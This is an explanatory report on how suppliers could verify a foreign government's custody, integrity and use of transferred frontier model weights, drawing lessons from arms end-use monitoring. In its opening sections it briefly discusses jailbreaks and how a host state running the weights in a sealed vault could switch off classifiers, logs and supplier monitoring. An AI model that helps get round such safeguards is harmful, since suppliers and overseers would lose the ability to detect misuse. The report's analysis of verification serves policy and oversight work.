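# Verifying how foreign governments use frontier model weights after transfer

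## What a government receives with the weights, and what there is to verify

Verifying the use of transferred model weights means checking what a foreign government does with its copy of an advanced AI model after the supplier, usually the company that trained the model, hands it over. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, come mainly from US companies, with Chinese developers some months behind. Most other governments use these models as ordinary customers do, by sending questions over a network to machines that the company or its cloud provider runs. Some would rather keep a copy in their own secured facility, a national vault. Such a transfer puts the weights on machines that the foreign government (the host state) owns or physically controls. The supplier then depends on a verifier, which may be its own staff, its government or a third party, to find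 out whether the host state is keeping to the agreement.

### Weights, inference and safeguards

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and by Chatham House's definition they determine its behaviour. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a study of Australia's options, cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for developing models at the frontier, but the weights are a set of files and cost almost nothing to copy. Running a trained model to get answers, known as inference, takes specialised chips but no further help from the developer. A government with the weights and enough chips can therefore keep using the model for as long as it likes, whatever happens to its relations with the supplier.

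Developers build safeguards into both the model and the software around it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. These refusals are part of the weights and transfer with them, although further training can weaken the refusals. Developers also add separate software around the model: filters on what users may send, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers for forbidden content), and logs that let staff review past use. None of this software is in the weights, and the model can produce answers without it, so after a transfer it works only for as long as the host state keeps running it.

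That outer layer matters a good deal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which concerned its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, said the company suspected that no provider could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards. Anthropic therefore tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive, and relied on monitoring to catch and shut down any that succeeded. For Fable it even required 30-day retention of customer data, a policy it admitted had real drawbacks with customers. If a model ran in an air-gapped vault, physically separated from outside networks, Anthropic would receive no data to retain.

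*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's account of its deal to supply the US military, describes a cloud-only deployment with safety software that OpenAI runs itself. OpenAI expected this design to let it independently verify that the customer stayed within its limits, "including running and updating classifiers". The customer in this case was OpenAI's own government, but the same reasoning creates a difficulty for foreign buyers, because a supplier that hands over the weights gives up the control over deployment that OpenAI planned to use for its checks.

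### Four ways to supply a model

Suppliers can stop well short of a hand-over. The four arrangements below run in order of how much the supplier gives up.

| Arrangement | Machines | Updates | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Supplier or its cloud provider, often abroad | Supplier | Supplier or its cloud provider |
| Supplier-run cloud inside the country | Supplier or its cloud provider, on the host state's soil | Supplier | Supplier or cloud provider, within limits set by contract and encryption |
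| Sealed machine on government premises | Government has the hardware; supplier's locked software governs what runs on it | Supplier prepares them, government lets them in | On the machine; government decides what leaves the building |
| Full hand-over | Government | Government, if it receives new versions at all | Government, if it keeps any |

Governments normally get remote access, which lets the supplier change a classifier overnight or suspend an account without any action by the customer. Even programmes that companies market as supporting national sovereignty mostly fall in the first two rows. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, counted 18 projects under OpenAI's programme for governments as of June 2026 and concluded that the company sells access to its models rather than ownership of them.

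Hosting a cloud inside a country changes where the machines are more than it changes who controls them. Australia's GovAI platform for public servants runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and Amazon will operate the country's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, due in 2027. In Merchant's view, the American companies keep the chips and the operating decisions. But a cloud operator cannot always see what its customers store. Microsoft lets some customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud, which makes their stored data unreadable to Microsoft. In France, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe, local companies run clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology and control administrative access. The company that sets a model's usage rules may also not be the one that operates the cloud, so it may not have the logs.

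With a sealed machine, the weights are inside a government building, as they are in the Singapore government data centres that run Google's Gemini, but the supplier's software is meant to let officials query the model without copying or altering it. This protection depends largely on how well the machine resists attack by an owner with a state's resources. Such designs usually rely on confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data and code encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* expresses doubt that the confidentiality this provides is secure against all state-level capabilities.

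A full hand-over also removes the seal. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate its military contract if the government broke the terms, and on a cloud that OpenAI controls, termination can end access. If the weights were in a national vault, the model would keep running after the contract ended. The supplier could still withhold the next version. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset", since every new model needs a fresh transfer and a country that stops receiving them falls steadily behind. That gives the supplier some leverage, but it works slowly and doesn't restrict how the host state uses the copy it already has.

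### Custody, integrity and use

The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification, in general terms, as the ability to attest to another party's actions. With transferred weights, there are three things to verify. Custody is where the copy is and whether anyone has made another. Integrity is whether the model and its safeguards are still as the supplier delivered them. Use is what the host state does with the model and whether the agreement allows it.

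Custody is harder to establish for a file than for a weapon. An inspector can count missiles in a depot, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so finding the weights in the vault doesn't rule out other copies. A verifier can check the file's integrity by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short number computed from its contents, with that of the supplier's original. A match doesn't show that the system the ministry uses is running this file with its filters switched on. One way to check this is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software and model it is running.

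Suppose a supplier licenses a model to an interior ministry for defending government networks. Analysts give it server records, and it picks out logins at odd hours and accounts that have suddenly begun to contact one another. A year later the same analysts give it the telephone and email records of journalists and opposition politicians, and ask who has been in touch with whom. This use breaks the agreement, but custody and integrity both hold, because the weights have not left the vault, their fingerprint still matches, and every filter is running. The model's trained refusals may never be triggered, because searching records for unusual contacts is the job the ministry licensed it to do.

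The breach lies in whose records the analysts used, and why. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the use of an AI system in a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military, as something that could be verified. A check that coarse would miss the breach, because both of the ministry's tasks would count as government security work. A finer check needs the prompts and the data, or an insider willing to talk. The board counts legal protection for whistleblowers as one of four routes to verification, alongside human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and hardware mechanisms.

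Custody and integrity still matter for judging use. Logs are good evidence only if the software that writes them is intact, and the vault's logs don't cover a copy running somewhere else. But a change to the model doesn't always point to abuse. The ministry might retrain it to work better in the national language and keep using it to defend networks, which could breach the integrity terms even though the use stayed within the agreement.

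Research on auditing AI companies suggests that a confident answer about use may be far off. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the audited organisation only at the highest level, and the paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. It also warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the software and user behaviour change. The paper covers companies, many of which have commercial reasons to invite an auditor in, whereas a ministry with a secret surveillance programme has strong reasons to keep one out.

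### Why governments want a copy, and why suppliers want checks

Governments fear losing access to models, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter ordering the suspension came from the Commerce Department. Fable 5 returned after only 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

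The political effect was larger. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that Washington had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had cut off its allies as a side effect, without seriously considering them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held that same month, records that the reaction abroad focused more on an American "kill switch" than on the dangerous capabilities the episode had revealed. The worry predated the order. In February, Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) described many countries as hedging against the chance that Washington would change the rules or use their dependence as leverage.

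The other motive is secrecy. The questions a defence or intelligence agency asks a model reveal what it is investigating and what it does not know, and the files it attaches may list unrepaired weaknesses in its own networks. Storing the data locally gives only partial protection. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that American jurisdiction still reaches those machines. In Australia, The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* argued for running the most sensitive agencies on a locally hosted model, with a guarantee that no foreign directive could reach the "off-switch". A copy of the weights in a national vault would meet both concerns, but the weights would age, and nearly every country would still depend on American-designed chips to run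 them.

Suppliers also have a serious case for verification. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too, and after a transfer the supplier no longer controls the monitoring that was supposed to catch those attackers. The weights could also be stolen from the vault. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are published. Giving one state a copy is not publication, but a theft could have the same result. Finally, OpenAI publicly rules out the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, and a company that has made such a promise needs a way to know whether its customers are keeping it.

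Measures that protect one side expose the other. A supplier could use a live connection to spot and stop a government's use of the model for surveillance, but the supplier or Washington could also use it to read the government's queries or cut off its access. Replacing the connection with a visiting inspector reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an inspector who reads the logs learns the secrets in them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

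The Stanford FSI memo outlines a possible bargain in which the United States would offer assured access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. It acknowledges that many governments do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that commitments framed around catastrophic risks matter little to countries with more pressing economic concerns. According to the memo, the deal is most viable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

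### What is publicly known

As of late 2026, there was no known public account of a company giving a foreign government a full copy of its frontier weights under a tested system for verifying their use. Merchant mentions physically transferring closed models into classified environments as one way Australia could hold weights, but gives no example. Governments can download open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, but these trail the frontier, and downloading one gives the developer no access to the government's machines.

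The gap in the public record is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because many air-gapped deployments are classified, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. The deployments they can name are systems in Malaysia and Amazon's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. Even in these cases, the existence of a disconnected cloud doesn't show whether a frontier model runs on it, or on what terms.

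The best-documented case close to a hand-over is domestic. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, announced in August that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press report that an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI had said that researchers with security clearance would review use cases. The laboratory did not state in its announcement who runs the filters or keeps the logs, so it is hard to tell whether Venado is closer to a sealed machine or a full hand-over. A foreign vault would be a harder setting because the supplier's staff would need another state's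 permission to be present.

It is also unclear whether Washington would allow a foreign transfer. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the Trump administration had not yet released its framework for AI models, which left open whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments. A few weeks earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British government testers tried them. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and it was asking only to test the models, which is much less than keeping a copy.

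## How arms suppliers check on weapons after delivery

Arms exporters have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A government that sells missiles to another government still wants to know where they are, whether anyone has tampered with them and how the buyer uses them. The United States, the world's largest supplier, has two programmes for end-use monitoring, which means checking that a buyer uses an item for the agreed purpose, secures it as agreed and does not transfer it without permission. The Department of Defense runs Golden Sentry for weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The State Department runs Blue Lantern for weapons that American companies sell abroad under export licences.

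The fullest public evidence on Golden Sentry is in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. GAO traced suspected violations from the first report to the final memo and found that many of the problems arose after inspectors had finished their work.

### Three kinds of violation

Two American laws, the Arms Export Control Act and the Foreign Assistance Act, set out three ways a buyer can break an arms agreement: using an item for an unauthorised purpose (a purpose violation), passing it to someone the United States has not approved (a transfer violation), or failing to keep it secure (a security violation). In the terms used for model weights, purpose violations concern use, while transfer and security violations mostly concern custody. There is no separate category for integrity, but Pentagon rules require officials to report any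 sign that a buyer has tampered with an item or reverse engineered it.

The agreement for each sale normally states what the buyer may use the item for. If it doesn't, the law provides a default list of permitted uses, including internal security, legitimate self-defence and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. These terms are broad enough that an interior ministry could claim that using a licensed AI model on journalists' records counts as internal security.

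Every buyer must also let US representatives observe and review how it uses the items. This requirement is in *End Use Monitoring*, the current rulebook of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon body that manages Golden Sentry. For items on the US munitions list, sales agreements made since late 1999 must also reserve the US government's right to verify credible reports of unauthorised use.

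The main penalty is the loss of future supplies. Either the President or Congress can determine that a buyer has committed a substantial violation, judged by the quantities involved or the gravity of the consequences. The buyer then cannot receive more American arms until the President determines that the violation has stopped and has satisfactory assurances that it won't happen again. However, if the President certifies that cutting the buyer off would significantly harm US security, cash sales and deliveries under earlier sales may continue unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. Cutting off supplies doesn't recover weapons the buyer already has, and a supplier of model weights would have the same limited leverage.

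The law separately requires the State Department to tell Congress promptly when it receives information that a substantial violation "may have occurred", and immediately when an unauthorised transfer of any size has taken place.

### How Golden Sentry works

The checks begin before delivery, when the United States obtains assurances from the buyer about authorised use, retransfer and protection. DSCA's *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring* lists these assurances among the key elements of the programme. For the most sensitive items, a US military department must also inspect the building where the buyer will store them. With a few exceptions, such as night vision devices, these items can go only to sites the department has certified, and the buyer must correct or compensate for any weakness before they arrive. The department sends DSCA the serial numbers before shipment so that inspectors can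 later check the items against them.

After delivery, a small military office in the US embassy does most of the checking. It carries out two kinds of monitoring, routine and enhanced.

Routine monitoring applies to everything the US government transfers, except items under stricter rules. Each embassy office only has to check one American item per quarter, and can do so while visiting a base for another reason. On one visit that GAO auditors joined, officials saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance, then recorded on a form that they had found no potential violation. These casual observations sometimes reveal possible violations. In another country, an official noticed markings on American vehicles which suggested that the buyer had moved them to a unit the US government had not authorised.

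Under enhanced monitoring, officials inventory the items by serial number once a year and assess the security of the place where they are stored. One embassy office told GAO that an inventory had revealed the loss of some night vision devices. One official said that he always checked the seals on missile containers during an inventory, and that if a seal was broken, he examined the missile for tampering.

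The seals are tamper-evident, so a broken seal shows that someone has opened the container, even if they didn't take or change anything. The digital fingerprint of a model file doesn't show whether someone has copied the weights.

Inspectors can't count everything this way, so the Pentagon has to choose which items to include. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) requires a general, an admiral or a senior civil servant to endorse each new recommendation from the military departments. DSCA issued the memo in May, after an executive order called for clearer criteria. The three criteria are whether the item contains critical military technology, has built-in cryptography, and is easy to carry off and use in an attack, as a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile is. They all concern what would happen if the item or its secrets reached the wrong hands, not the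 risk that the lawful owner might misuse it.

When the buyer uses a missile in testing, training or combat, it notifies the embassy office so that the missile can be removed from the inventory. The office checks that these notices arrive on time. Tracking serial numbers accounts for each missile but doesn't show whether its target was lawful.

DSCA also sends its own teams to grade both the buyer and the embassy office, on a scale from "Outstanding" to "Unsatisfactory". It draws up a two-year schedule and, 90 days before a visit, identifies the items it wants to see. The embassy office confirms access to each site about two weeks before the team arrives. If the team can't get permission to enter, that counts against the buyer. Advance notice does little to weaken an inventory check, because a buyer would still find it hard to produce a missile that has left the country. It would matter more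 for a check on how a buyer behaves from week to week.

DSCA's director can order a more flexible check, called a focused assessment, when intelligence or other sources indicate that a buyer may be using American items in ways that break US law or policy. This comes closest to an investigation of use, but it requires prior evidence of possible misuse. For some items, the United States can also demand extra controls at the buyer's expense, such as keeping the items in American custody or monitoring them electronically. In war zones, DSCA may let the buyer count its own weapons and report the results, under a rule it introduced in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

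### What happened to 158 suspected violations

GAO's auditors worked from June 2024 to August 2025 and looked at incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. They used a DSCA database of potential violations, examined 12 incidents closely, interviewed officials at ten embassy offices and watched inventory checks in five countries. They chose the 12 incidents for variety, not as a statistical sample. The audit covers transfers between governments, not commercial sales under Blue Lantern.

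By February 2025 the database contained 158 incidents. State Department officials said that they learned of potential violations mainly from the embassy offices' monitoring. But 12 incidents surfaced through news or social media, including CNN, *Time*, *The New York Times* and X. Buyers themselves reported 15, which involved lost items, storage problems and modifications. Visiting DSCA teams identified four, and two came through intelligence channels. The database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so the real number of violations could be much higher. It is also missing some reported incidents. GAO found three that had gone directly to the State Department and were never added.

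The State Department had not told embassy officials what to report, so they used their own judgement. Officials in four countries said that if they found a problem such as the wrong type of lock on a storage door, they might first try to fix it with the buyer. That is reasonable for a lock, but a defence official also told GAO that embassy staff might not report poorly secured night vision devices, for fear of disrupting relations with the host government. Embassy inspectors have to keep working with the people they inspect. A company whose staff maintained a model in a foreign vault would be in a similar position, and would also have a contract to protect.

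The State Department often did not follow up on the reports that did reach it. Of the 53 incidents still open in February 2025, the department had known about 23 for more than three years. In April 2022 it learned that an adversary had obtained American items, including an anti-tank missile. The database contained the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, yet the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. Another official did not remember a 2020 report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. Better detection would not have helped in either case, because the department already had the information.

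The records were also poor. For 76 of the 158 incidents, the database had nothing on the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. Another 30 were closed with some information but no clear finding. Together, these made up 106 incidents, about two-thirds of the total, for which an official in another office could not look up a clear finding. When GAO asked for paperwork on its 12 selected incidents, the State Department could document findings or actions for two. Officials said that they kept no official records and searched their email instead, so the history of a case could be lost when somebody left.

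While those 12 incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries concerned. The sales weren't necessarily wrong, since the suspicions may have been unfounded. But before a new sale, an embassy is supposed to consider whether the buyer can use weapons as intended and keep them safe, which is hard to do well if nobody has recorded how the last case ended.

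The State Department reported three violations to Congress over the period. It described one, a security violation, in an informal briefing. The other two involved a hostile armed group operating American vehicles in a single country. The department classed all three as not substantial, so none triggered the law's main penalty. For more than 150 other incidents, it could not show that it had decided whether Congress needed to know. Officials told GAO that they usually considered a report only after confirming a violation, although the law requires one when a substantial violation may have occurred.

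The State Department sometimes acted when it confirmed a violation. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In another case, it confirmed that a buyer had moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved, and wrote to the buyer.

GAO made six recommendations, mostly for written procedures, deadlines and records, and the State Department agreed to all of them. Outside experts were more alarmed. Kathi Lynn Austin, one of the specialists interviewed by The Intercept (2025), called it "really shocking" how far the United States had fallen behind.

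### Why purpose violations are hard to find

None of the three violations reported to Congress was a purpose violation, largely because of how the Pentagon set up its monitoring. In November 2022, GAO reported in a study of equipment misuse in Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador that Golden Sentry's activities were not designed to identify purpose violations. It recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether the programme gives reasonable assurance that buyers use American equipment only as intended, and plan how to fix any deficiencies. In September 2024, defence officials replied that they were working with the State Department on a study to evaluate the programme.

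The department rejected a related recommendation that DSCA develop policies for recording and tracking reports of misuse. Officials later said their guidance already covered this. GAO disagreed, and its 2025 audit found that DSCA's regional managers entered incidents into the database in different ways, which made trends hard to see.

The rulebook defines end-use monitoring as verifying that buyers use, store and dispose of items according to the agreement, but it gives Golden Sentry the objective of ensuring compliance with "technology control requirements". The procedures mostly serve that objective. An official with a list of serial numbers sees weapons in storage on one day of the year, which is good evidence about custody but fairly poor evidence about how the army used them during the rest of the year.

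American officials do sometimes learn how buyers use the weapons. The rulebook tells embassy officials to keep informed about how buyers use white phosphorus and cluster munitions in operations, and DSCA teams have occasionally come across possible unauthorised use on their visits. Since 2023 the State Department has also had a procedure for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials work out whether an American item was involved, assess whether there may have been a violation, and then decide what to do. Much like DSCA's focused assessments, the procedure starts when a report arrives from elsewhere.

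Even when someone notices possible misuse, the contract may be too vague to establish a violation. In one of the 12 incidents, DSCA reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that this was not a violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and it told the embassy to get the requirements clarified. A licence for model weights could easily have the same weakness. If it allowed use for "defending government networks", for example, an agency could argue that a journalist's source inside a ministry is a threat to the network.

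Weapons tend to be used outdoors, where soldiers can be filmed with them, munitions leave fragments, and neighbours and reporters notice. The American system relies on such outside reports to check what buyers use weapons for. A model running on a closed network may leave no sign of misuse outside the building, so inspectors could not count on similar reports.

### Blue Lantern and its "unfavorable" cases

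Blue Lantern covers weapons exported by American companies, which must apply to the State Department for a licence and name the foreign companies, agents and end users involved. Officials can try to confirm that the foreign parties exist and that the order is real before granting the licence, and again before the goods leave. After shipment, they can check whether the goods arrived and whether the recipient is keeping to the terms on use, transfer and security. The Commerce Department has its own checks for civilian goods with military uses.

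Officials compare names on licence applications with a watch list, and a match can prompt a check. The list had about 295,000 entries in fiscal year 2025, up from about 241,000 the year before, according to summaries of the State Department's annual results by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks started | 292, in 70 countries | More than 390, in 82 countries |
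| Cases closed | 341 | More than 350 |
| Unfavourable cases | 123 (36%) | 27%, or roughly 95 |
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information or unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Party not covered by the licence | 22 | Not among the leading causes |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Order or receipt of goods not confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| Unauthorised re-export or transfer | 4 | Not among the leading causes |
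| Existence of foreign party not confirmed | 1 | 9 |

The causes listed for 2025 add up to 118, more than the number of unfavourable cases, so some cases presumably had more than one cause.

In its account of the 2019 results, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described unfavourable cases as those in which officials found inconsistencies with the information on the licence application or could not verify it. An unfavourable result is therefore not a finding of guilt, and the group might include a company that has moved offices as well as a front company for smugglers. In 2024, only four of the 123 unfavourable cases were attributed to unauthorised re-export or transfer, which is what most people would understand by diversion. The most common cause in both 2019 and 2024 was that somebody refused to cooperate.

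The percentage also doesn't show how often American arms exports go wrong. Officials choose many of the cases because something already looks suspicious, so the rate should be higher than for exports in general. Regional figures also vary widely from year to year. In South and Central Asia, the unfavourable share rose from 17% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, but the region accounted for only 4% of the checks started that year, so a few cases could have caused the rise.

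After an unfavourable result, the State Department can deny the licence, return the application without action, remove a party from it, add a name to the watch list, or refer the case to its compliance office. This works best before shipment, when the goods are still in the United States and refusing the licence stops the sale. Neither year's list of leading causes of unfavourable results includes misuse by an approved end user. The programme is better at establishing who a buyer is than what the buyer does later. If a foreign ministry of defence bought model weights, the supplier would already know who the buyer was and would need to check how it used them.

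### Inspections written into the sale: Switzerland and Germany

Switzerland and Germany make some export licences conditional on a right to inspect the weapons after delivery. Both countries had traditionally relied on a written promise from the buyer. In the Swiss version, the non-re-export declaration, the buyer's government promises not to sell, lend or give the weapons to anyone abroad without Swiss consent. The Swiss rules, which Omnilex publishes in English as the *Ordinance on War Materiel*, let the licensing authority reserve a right to check on site when there is an increased risk that the weapons will reach an undesirable recipient.

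Since November 2012, Switzerland has had the option of visiting recipient countries to check on weapons it exported. Officials had made 65 such visits in 40 countries, or around five a year, according to *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), a dossier from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, which licenses arms exports. Switzerland exported war materiel to 60 countries in 2024, and officials made visits that year to Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India. The dossier doesn't give the number of visits in which officials found a problem.

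In early February 2025, a Swiss delegation went to Jordan to check on weapons under a signed right of inspection. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Jordan did not let the inspectors see some of the weapons, and that they found "no trace" of others. The findings became public when the Swiss broadcaster SRF obtained a report by SECO, Switzerland's economic affairs secretariat, under freedom-of-information rules. Swissinfo mentions no penalty for Jordan. The signed right gave the Swiss grounds to visit and a clear breach to cite, but it did not get them access to all the weapons.

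The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* (2024) reports allegations that 645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition went to Ukraine in July 2023 through the buyer, a private Polish firm. The case came to light that November. SECO investigated, and now requires a written declaration from private recipients before it approves a re-export to them.

Swiss voters have since narrowed the system. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% approved an amendment that no longer requires buyers to declare in every case that they will not re-export the weapons (Xinhua, *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules*, 2026). The government can still demand the declaration when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it. But the inspections exist to enforce the declaration, and Swissinfo reported before the vote that Switzerland would also be unable to carry out on-site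 checks after a sale without one. *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026) reports that supporters wanted to help the Swiss defence industry, while critics feared that extremists and lawless states would get Swiss weapons more easily. Inspections make a supplier less attractive to buyers who have a choice, and AI companies competing for government contracts would face the same pressure.

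Germany adopted rules for post-delivery checks in 2015 and has carried out checks since 2017. The rules, set out in the government's report on 2025 arms exports (Bundesregierung, 2026), apply to small arms, light weapons and certain other firearms going to countries outside the EU, NATO and a short list of close partners. The buyer must consent to a later visit before Germany will license the export. Inspectors then check whether the weapons are still with the government body that was supposed to receive them. The German government says it has made many visits, and in 2025 its inspectors went to Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil.

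Germany's inspections cover only a small share of its arms exports. In 2025, licences for small arms and light weapons to countries outside the privileged group came to about €21 million, out of €13.3 billion for arms of all kinds. If inspectors find a breach, or if the buyer refuses a visit it had agreed to, Germany suspends further arms supplies until the buyer has put the matter right. Because Germany treats a refusal like a breach, inspectors don't have to prove that a buyer who blocks a visit has misused the weapons. The rule depends on Germany being willing to lose further sales, but it is probably the German rule that would transfer most easily to an agreement on model weights.

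German inspectors check only whether the buyer still has the weapons, so a rifle that soldiers have fired at demonstrators can pass if it is in the right armoury with the right serial number. A paper published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2025), a political foundation close to the German Greens, points out that Germany makes its substantive assessment of an arms export before granting the licence. It calls for checks after delivery on how buyers use the weapons, arguing that German arms now go to crisis regions more often than before, which raises the risk of unlawful use.

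## Arms checks in wartime: Ukraine, Israel and Yemen

Annual inventories work only if inspectors can reach the weapons. In a war they often can't, because the embassy has sent its staff home or the missiles have already gone to the front. Buyers also use the weapons most during war. American auditors have examined three such cases. In Ukraine and Israel, US officials fell far behind on counting the sensitive equipment subject to stricter checks, known as enhanced monitoring. In the Yemen war, US officials made little effort to find out whether Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were using American arms unlawfully.

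An overdue inventory is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The item may be in the right depot, in use at the front or destroyed, and the database entry can look the same in each case. Showing diversion (a weapon reaching someone the United States has not approved) or misuse by the lawful owner requires separate evidence. The audits of Ukraine and Israel mostly measured how many items the Pentagon had failed to inventory.

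### Ukraine: over $1 billion of items overdue for a count

Until Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the US embassy office in Kyiv had to check the serial number of every item under enhanced monitoring within 90 days of its arrival, and then once a year. On 12 February the State Department ordered most embassy staff to leave. Six days later, US European Command suspended the inspections. Over the next few months, thousands of sensitive items arrived when almost nobody was there to count them.

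The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined the first 16 months of the war. Its *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) estimates that by 2 June 2023 Ukraine had received $1.699 billion worth of items under enhanced monitoring, including Javelin anti-tank missiles, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and night vision devices. Items worth $1.005 billion, or 59% of the total value, were overdue for an inventory. By number, 60% of the items were overdue, down from 87% in February, though the Pentagon removed the exact count from the public version.

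One reason was a shortage of staff. From July 2022 the embassy office tried to count weapons at logistics hubs in a neighbouring country before they crossed the border, but in March 2023 it had only one US government employee and three local staff there. Inside Ukraine, security restrictions kept American officials out of most areas beyond Kyiv, according to GAO's *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024). State Department OIG's *Review of Department of State End-Use Monitoring in Ukraine* (2023) notes that, unlike some other US embassies in war zones, the embassy in Kyiv had no American troops to get inspectors into dangerous areas. Weapons often reached the front within days of arriving, and an embassy official told DoD OIG that there was no safe way to count them there.

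The Pentagon also had no procedure for enhanced monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, ten months into the invasion of Ukraine. GAO had reported a similar problem in 2009, when it found serious lapses in the tracking of weapons given to Afghan forces.

Part of the backlog came from inaccurate records. Ukraine told the embassy how many missiles it had fired but not which ones, so thousands of items that no longer existed stayed in the database as active and overdue. Staff at DSCA's help desk overlooked an email listing serial numbers for 14 months. The software gave some items due dates in 1970 and others in 2043.

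The Pentagon's acting policy chief objected to the findings, arguing that the government could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was keeping to the terms, and that perfectly accurate, up-to-date inventories were not feasible in a war. The point about inventories is fair for missiles, which can't be counted after they are fired, but less convincing for reusable equipment such as the Javelin's launch unit, which should still have been in Ukraine. DoD OIG also noted that in July 2023, 30% of the items sent to Ukraine were overdue for inventory because nobody had ever counted them, before or after the transfer.

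### Letting Ukraine count its own weapons

DSCA's rule of December 2022 allowed Ukrainian officers to count items themselves and send the results to the embassy. Under an agreement with the embassy office, they were to check serial numbers every quarter, or every six months for night vision devices, and report any loss within four days. American officials also located items by video call, email and text message. The Ukrainians had ten barcode scanners, which they kept at logistics sites behind the front.

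DoD OIG drew two samples from the database, one of items entered before the scanners came into use in October 2022 and one of items entered over roughly the next four months.

| Who had counted the item | Entered before October 2022 (129 reusable items) | Entered October 2022 to February 2023 (174 items of all types) |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, in the neighbouring country | 1 (1%) | 47 (27%) |
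| US officials, in Ukraine | 7 (5%) | 15 (9%) |
| Ukrainian forces | 0 | 73 (42%) |
| Nobody | 121 (94%) | 39 (22%) |

In the second sample, Ukrainian officers had counted more items than the Americans had. But the improvement is probably smaller than it looks. DSCA's help desk often learned that an item existed only when somebody scanned it, so unscanned items were less likely to be in the database.

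Reports of losses were slower. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) found that Ukrainian forces took an average of 301 days to produce a final report on a lost or destroyed item, about ten times as long as DSCA's manual allows. During that time, the supplier might not know whether an enemy had the item. By late November 2023, Ukrainian forces had reported losses worth $62.2 million. The auditors wanted European Command to review the reports for signs that Russia might have captured an item or that somebody had broken the terms of use. The command disagreed, saying this would need DSCA's approval.

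Pentagon officials told GAO that, as of October 2023, there was no credible evidence that advanced American weapons had been diverted from Ukraine. DoD OIG's evaluations did not cover diversion, although its criminal investigators were separately examining allegations. DSCA's central list of allegations was incomplete. It contained one claim that items had gone to Russian forces, but DSCA never received other claims that American officials in Poland had heard and thought matched Russian disinformation. DSCA also knew of a press claim that it had not recorded, which the Associated Press had reported to be baseless.

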